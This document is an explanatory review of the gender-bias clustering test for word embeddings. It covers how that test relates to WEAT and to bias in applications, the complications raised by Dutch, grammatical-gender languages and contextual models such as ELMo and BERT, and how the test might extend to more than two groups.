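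They didn't test clustering accuracy, but they left out Hard Debias because Gonen and Goldberg had found that it keeps words' neighbour clusters largely intact. They therefore expected it to change WEAT scores without changing behaviour in applications. The coreference results above contradict this. Hard Debias reduced the type-1 gap by about 30% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and Du and Joseph's gap fell by about as much. Debiasing can therefore affect an application even when the clusters survive.

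The main reply is that WEAT and the tests of applications measured different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that a WEAT word list about mathematics and arts has little to do with whether a program links doctors to *he*. They replaced the standard lists with the occupations and pronouns from WinoBias and made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias.

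| WEAT word lists | Application test | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias occupations and pronouns | WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Standard gender lists | WinoBias | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Words from the hate speech data | Hate speech, gender and race | −0.23 to 0.33 |

The word lists used for measuring may not be the only cause of the large difference between the first two rows. Katô and Miyao also used different lists to change the embeddings' bias, with words related to the WinoBias occupations for the first row and words related to careers, family, mathematics, science and arts for the second. The WinoBias gap may have varied less in the second case, leaving less variation for WEAT to predict.

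Matching the words didn't help much with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the vectors of individual words are a poor guide to the program's decision. They also warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT, because the F1 gap was still around 10 points when the WEAT score was zero.

Their result suggests that a fairer trial of the clustering test would use the 40 WinoBias occupations, labelled by their stereotypes. Chance accuracy would be about 56%. None of these studies ran this trial.

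Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, defend intrinsic measures for two reasons. An application's bias can come from its own training data as well as from the embedding, so an extrinsic test can't isolate the embedding's contribution. Some programs also use cosine similarity directly, for example to group documents, so the embedding's geometry affects their output without any further training. Both points justify measuring embeddings, but they don't show that a particular score predicts harm.

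### Evidence from language models

Later studies examined language models instead of static embeddings. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) compared five intrinsic measures with gender gaps in predicting people's professions from their biographies. Across five models, the correlations ranged in strength from 0.35 to 0.80, and one had the opposite sign to the others. With only five models, even a correlation of 0.80 isn't statistically significant. Delobelle and colleagues recommend combining several intrinsic measures with tests on applications.

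Papers from 2025 disagree on how well intrinsic measures predict bias in a model's behaviour. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes weak links in some studies that retrained models for a task, and stronger links in studies that used prompts or asked for summaries. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) describes intrinsic measures as insufficient for predicting bias in outputs. But *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) introduced a measure based on a model's internal representations that correlated positively with every behavioural measure tested on two Gemma 2 models. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to bias in its answers. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that the correlation between the two was mostly below 0.6 in five models.

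Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested whether the associations eight recent models made between surnames and social status predicted their decisions. The models guessed the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid whose records differed only in the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more points out of 100 for high status than it gave common ones, but its decisions hardly differed between the two groups. Across the models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20. With only eight models, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.8, so the study doesn't rule out a strong link.

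Direct tests of behaviour can also rank models inconsistently. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias, including WinoBias, on ten language models. Eight of the tests detected bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. The direction of the bias also varied, with models showing the usual stereotypes on WinoBias but mostly favouring women when made to choose between equally qualified candidates. A small WinoBias gap is therefore poor evidence about how a program would treat job applicants.

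### Choosing a combination of measures

The right combination depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Measures to use |
|---|---|
| Do words that leaned male or female still form two groups? | Clustering accuracy, with its chance level and control directions |
| Can a program still recover the words' original lean? | A linear classifier and an RBF SVM, tested on words kept out of training |
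| Which words still have mostly male-leaning or female-leaning neighbours? | The neighbour count for each word |
| Are neutral words still closer to one gender's names or pronouns? | Direct bias, and WEAT with several word lists |
| Does an application treat men and women differently? | A test of that application, repeated over several training runs |

Disagreement between the measures can help locate the remaining bias. If clustering accuracy and SVM accuracy are both near chance but WEAT is high, the remaining bias may be in the names or pronouns. If all the intrinsic measures are low but an application still has a gap, the application's training data may be the cause. A researcher can test this by keeping the embedding fixed and retraining the application on text with the genders swapped.

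## Running the test in other languages and on context-dependent models

Most published clustering scores come from English word embeddings. English suits the test because *he* and *she* each have one clear meaning and ordinary nouns have no grammatical gender. Other languages often lack one or both of these advantages. Models that compute a new vector for a word in each sentence raise further problems.

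### A Dutch outlier

Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis, in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020), ran the test on six static embeddings. In Dutch, *he* and *she* are *hij* and *zij*, but *zij* also means "they", so the difference between the two vectors would mix gender with number. They tried several other pairs, including *jongen* and *meisje* ("boy" and "girl"), and chose *man* and *vrouw* ("man" and "woman") to define the gender direction. They then clustered the 500 words at each end of that direction, before and after Hard Debias. The last column gives the WEAT effect size for mathematics and arts before debiasing.

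| Embedding | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | WEAT before |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 61.1% | 60.5% | 1.48 |
| COW, small | 100% | 100% | 1.76 |
| COW, big | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.71 |
| Sonar, 160 dimensions | 100% | 100% | 1.45 |
| Sonar, 320 dimensions | 99.8% | 99.8% | 1.17 |
| NLPL word2vec | 99.9% | 99.5% | 1.44 |

Five of the embeddings kept nearly perfect scores after Hard Debias, compared with 92.5% for the English Google News embedding. As in the English test, this may be partly because the labels came from a single word pair, while Hard Debias removed a direction based on several pairs.

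FastText looks by far the least biased by clustering score, but on all three WEAT gender tests it had the third or fourth largest effect of the six.

The way the words were chosen also guarantees that fastText had a gender lean to find. Every male-leaning word lies further towards *man* than every female-leaning word, so a flat boundary across that direction would separate the two groups perfectly. K-means must have split the words on something else, as in the two-axis example, or stopped at a poor solution.

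There are several candidates. FastText builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences in it, so words with the same ending tend to lie close together. Word frequency could also matter, as could vector length, since the paper's description of the test doesn't mention scaling the vectors. A researcher could narrow this down with three checks:

1. Run K-means from many starting points and compare the spread within its clusters with the spread within the two labelled groups. If the labelled groups are tighter, K-means stopped too early.
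2. Read the words at each end of the line between the cluster centres, and recompute the score with labels for word ending, frequency and vector length.
3. Train a linear classifier on some of the debiased words and test it on the rest.

The third check matters for the score after debiasing, when the two groups may overlap. If the classifier still labels nearly all the words correctly, the fastText embeddings still contain gender information despite the clustering accuracy of 60.5%. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis took the drop from 61.1% as a sign that Hard Debias can reduce clustering, but the drop amounts to six words in 1,000.

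### Nouns that cluster by grammar

In Spanish, French, Italian and German, every noun has a grammatical gender, and the words around it change to match. In Spanish, a good female nurse is *la buena enfermera* and a good male nurse is *el buen enfermero*. Nouns for things, such as spoons and water, also have a gender. Since an embedding learns from neighbouring words, feminine nouns end up with similar vectors whatever they mean. Zhou, Shi and colleagues concluded in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) that the clustering test can't be applied directly to such languages, because grouping by gender doesn't always indicate bias.

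Grammatical gender can affect a noun's vector as much as a stereotype does. In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) projected Italian nouns onto *lui* minus *lei* ("he" minus "she"). *Zuppa* ("soup", feminine) scored −0.079 and *secolo* ("century", masculine) scored 0.073. In comparable English vectors, *nurse* scored −0.10 and *manager* scored 0.06.

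McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, tested nouns for objects such as the sun and the moon, which have opposite genders in German and Spanish. In both languages, masculine nouns were closer to male words and feminine nouns to female words, with a WEAT effect size of 1.9. The objects' meanings are unlikely to explain this pattern, because the nouns' genders are reversed between the two languages. The association of men with careers and women with family was weaker and not statistically significant in either language.

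Suppose 90% of the male-leaning words on a Spanish list are masculine nouns and 90% of the female-leaning words are feminine nouns. K-means would then score 90% by splitting the list purely by grammatical gender, even if the embedding contained no stereotypes.

Hard Debias doesn't remove the effect of grammatical gender on the similarity between nouns. Gonen and colleagues compared 529 pairs of nouns for objects and ideas. In Italian, the average cosine similarity was 0.442 for pairs with the same gender and 0.385 for pairs with different genders, a gap of 0.057. The gap for the English translations was only 0.009. Hard Debias set every noun's projection onto the gender direction to zero but left a gap of 0.049.

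Changing the training text worked much better. Putting the words around the Italian nouns into the feminine form, while leaving the nouns themselves alone, cut the gap to 0.013. In German, replacing the surrounding words with their dictionary forms cut the gap from 0.076 to 0.043, the same as in the English translations. Simpler versions, made before errors in the language tools were corrected by hand, removed only 35% of the excess gap in Italian and 12% in German.

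Zhou and colleagues handle grammar in finished embeddings. They trained a linear classifier on about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns to find a grammatical direction, d_g, and subtracted it from the main axis of word pairs such as *mujer* and *hombre* ("woman" and "man"):

d_s = d − (d · d_g) d_g

Here d is the main axis and d_g has length 1. Most of the Spanish object nouns they plotted lie near zero on the resulting direction, d_s. For occupations, they measure whether the masculine and feminine forms lean equally far in opposite directions, so *enfermera* may lean female as long as *enfermero* leans male by the same amount. *Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Hindi and Marathi* (2022) also compares paired masculine and feminine forms.

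Neither study clustered the words. A researcher could use d_s to label words for the clustering test, but K-means might still split them by grammatical gender, because removing one direction leaves other differences tied to it. It would be safer to also put equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns on each side of the list, so that a split by grammatical gender would score 50%.

### Translated word lists

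Lauscher and colleagues clustered translations of the WEAT word sets in fastText embeddings for six languages.

| Language | Science and art | Flowers and insects |
|---|---|---|
| German | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Spanish | 99.8% | 100% |
| Italian | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Russian | 62.0% | 96.7% |
| Croatian | 98.6% | 57.0% |
| Turkish | 99.3% | 86.3% |

Russian scores near chance on one list and Croatian on the other, so a low score can't be a general property of either embedding. WEAT found no significant link between science and men in Italian, Croatian or German, so the high scores aren't good evidence of gender bias.

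In *AraWEAT*, Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues (2020) did the same in Arabic. When an English word had both a masculine and a feminine translation, they included both so that the translation wouldn't introduce a bias. They also trained embeddings on Arabic news from different years and found that mathematical and artistic words became steadily easier to cluster between 2007 and 2017, which they interpret as growing implicit gender bias. But the accuracy averaged only 63% across the yearly embeddings, a few points above chance for 16 words, and a clearer separation of mathematics from art may have nothing to do with gender.

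### One word, many vectors

Models such as ELMo and BERT compute a word's vector from the whole sentence, so a researcher must decide which vector to cluster.

Testing a context-dependent model first requires choosing the sentences that supply each word's vector. If *nurse* comes from a sentence that also contains *she*, its vector may reflect the pronoun as well as the word. Templates such as "This is a …" avoid this and give every word the same context, but they suit nouns better than adjectives. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, compared templates with Wikipedia sentences for Spanish and French nouns in BERT-type models. They estimated a grammatical gender direction from each kind of sentence and removed it from the nouns' vectors. In all six combinations of language and model, removing the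 template direction eliminated 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points more of the difference between masculine and feminine nouns than removing the Wikipedia direction did.

Averaging a word's vectors over several sentences reduces the influence of any one sentence. Suppose two groups of words are centred at +1 and −1 on a gender axis with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each sentence shifts a word at random with a standard deviation of 2. With one sentence per word, a boundary at zero puts 69% of the words on the correct side. Averaging over 20 sentences raises this to 93%. A low score from single sentences may therefore just reflect noise.

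Context-dependent models such as BERT compute a vector for each word at every layer. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, trained a linear classifier on BERT's vectors for pronouns that referred to various occupations. They concluded that gender bias enters at the fifth layer, so a clustering score from one layer might not hold for another. BERT also splits some words into pieces, whose vectors must be combined to get one vector per word. Xiao and Li averaged the pieces' vectors and used only the final layer.

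Vectors from context-dependent models often lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. If the average cosine is 0.9, vectors of length 1 are typically about 0.45 apart, compared with 1.41 for vectors at right angles. This wouldn't affect K-means if all distances shrank equally, but a few coordinates with very large values can account for much of the remaining variation, and K-means may then split the words along those coordinates.

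### The test on ELMo

Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, chose ELMo because it gives one vector per whole word. They used Gonen and Goldberg's list of 500 male-leaning and 500 female-leaning words, minus any that didn't occur in their news corpus. They picked one random sentence for each word, clustered the words' vectors, and repeated this ten times with different sentences.

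| Measure | ELMo, average | ELMo, range | Google News after Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 70.1% | 69.1–71.3% | 92.5% |
| SVM accuracy | 85.6% | 83.3–88.4% | 88.9% |
| Profession–neighbour correlation | 0.89 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.606 |

Basta and colleagues concluded from the clustering score that ELMo had much less bias than even a debiased static embedding. The other two measures don't support that conclusion, since the SVM recovered nearly as many labels from ELMo as from the debiased vectors, and ELMo's professions had more strongly gendered neighbours. Basta and colleagues recommend giving these two measures more weight when evaluating debiasing methods for context-dependent models.

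Noise from single sentences can't fully explain the K-means accuracy of 70.1%, because the SVM also used vectors from single sentences and reached 85.6%. Differences unrelated to gender probably affected the K-means split too.

The comparison is also unfair to the static embedding. The labels came from the Google News vectors, which made those vectors easier to cluster accurately than ELMo's. A better baseline would be a second static embedding, trained on other text and scored with the same labels. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) gives another reason to doubt that ELMo is nearly unbiased. It reports that ELMo's vectors systematically encode gender and that male pronouns are three times as common as female ones in its training text.

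### Professions rated by people

Yarrabelly and colleagues also ran a clustering test, but only on static word2vec vectors, despite their paper's title. They trained the vectors on a small extract from Wikipedia and clustered 91 professions, 46 male-stereotyped and 45 female-stereotyped according to crowd ratings collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The scores are averages over 15 runs.

| Embedding | Clustering accuracy |
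|---|---|
| Original word2vec | 58.0% |
| Hard Debias | 58.3% |
| Double-Hard Debias | 57.1% |
| Paired gendered words merged into one word | 59.7% |
| Training with a gender prediction task | 57.4% |
| First names masked | 58.4% |
| First names masked, with gender prediction | 51.6% |

The original embedding scored 58.0%, probably in part because the labels came from people instead of the vectors. Using human labels makes the test less circular, but the low starting score leaves little room for improvement. The chance level for 91 words is about 54%, and a random split scores above 60% roughly one time in twenty. None of these scores, even the original, is clearly above chance.

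Yarrabelly and colleagues suggest that names may carry more bias than gendered words do, partly because masking names gave a lower score than merging gendered words. But the difference is 1.3 percentage points, or about one profession. Their best method's score of 51.6% is also hard to interpret without the cluster sizes.

### Use of the test since then

Studies that apply the clustering test to sentence embeddings or large language models are hard to find. Researchers who had the test available often used other methods for newer models. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis clustered static vectors but tested two Dutch BERT-type models with SEAT, a version of WEAT that places the words in template sentences and compares the sentence vectors. Yarrabelly and colleagues used SEAT and classifiers for BERT, and Xiao and Li used projection.

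The 2019 paper is still often cited. *Guilt by Association*, an October 2026 paper on gender bias, cites it. Recent bias research also uses k-means with two clusters for other purposes. Itzhak and colleagues, for example, used it to group whole language models by their cognitive biases.

### More than two groups

Race and religion usually involve more than two groups and have no word pair like *he* and *she* to define a direction. WEAT's race tests represent groups by first names. *AraWEAT* omits these tests because names are hard to translate and because bias against African Americans is arguably less prominent in Arabic-speaking cultures. Researchers therefore need to choose suitable groups and names for each society.

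With several groups, a word's lean towards group j could be

lean(w, j) = mean of cos(w, a) over the words for group j − mean of cos(w, b) over the words for all other groups

The researcher would take the same number of top words for each group, drop any word that appeared on more than one list, and set the number of clusters to the number of groups. The researcher should leave the names themselves out of the test, because names from different communities may separate by language or country alone.

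The score then needs the best matching of clusters to labels. There are two possible matchings for two groups, six for three and 120 for five. For three groups of equal size and three equal clusters, the chance level is approximately

chance level ≈ 1/3 + 0.64/√n

This gives about 35% for 999 words and about 46% for 24 words. Shuffling the labels gives the chance level for any number of groups.

A single score is also less informative with three groups than with two. If K-means isolates one group perfectly but mixes the other two evenly, it scores 67%, and it could score the same by separating all three moderately well. The researcher should therefore report how many words from each group land in each cluster. Running the two-cluster test on every pair of groups would also show which ones separate, but five groups would require ten tests, and one of them could easily look significant by chance.
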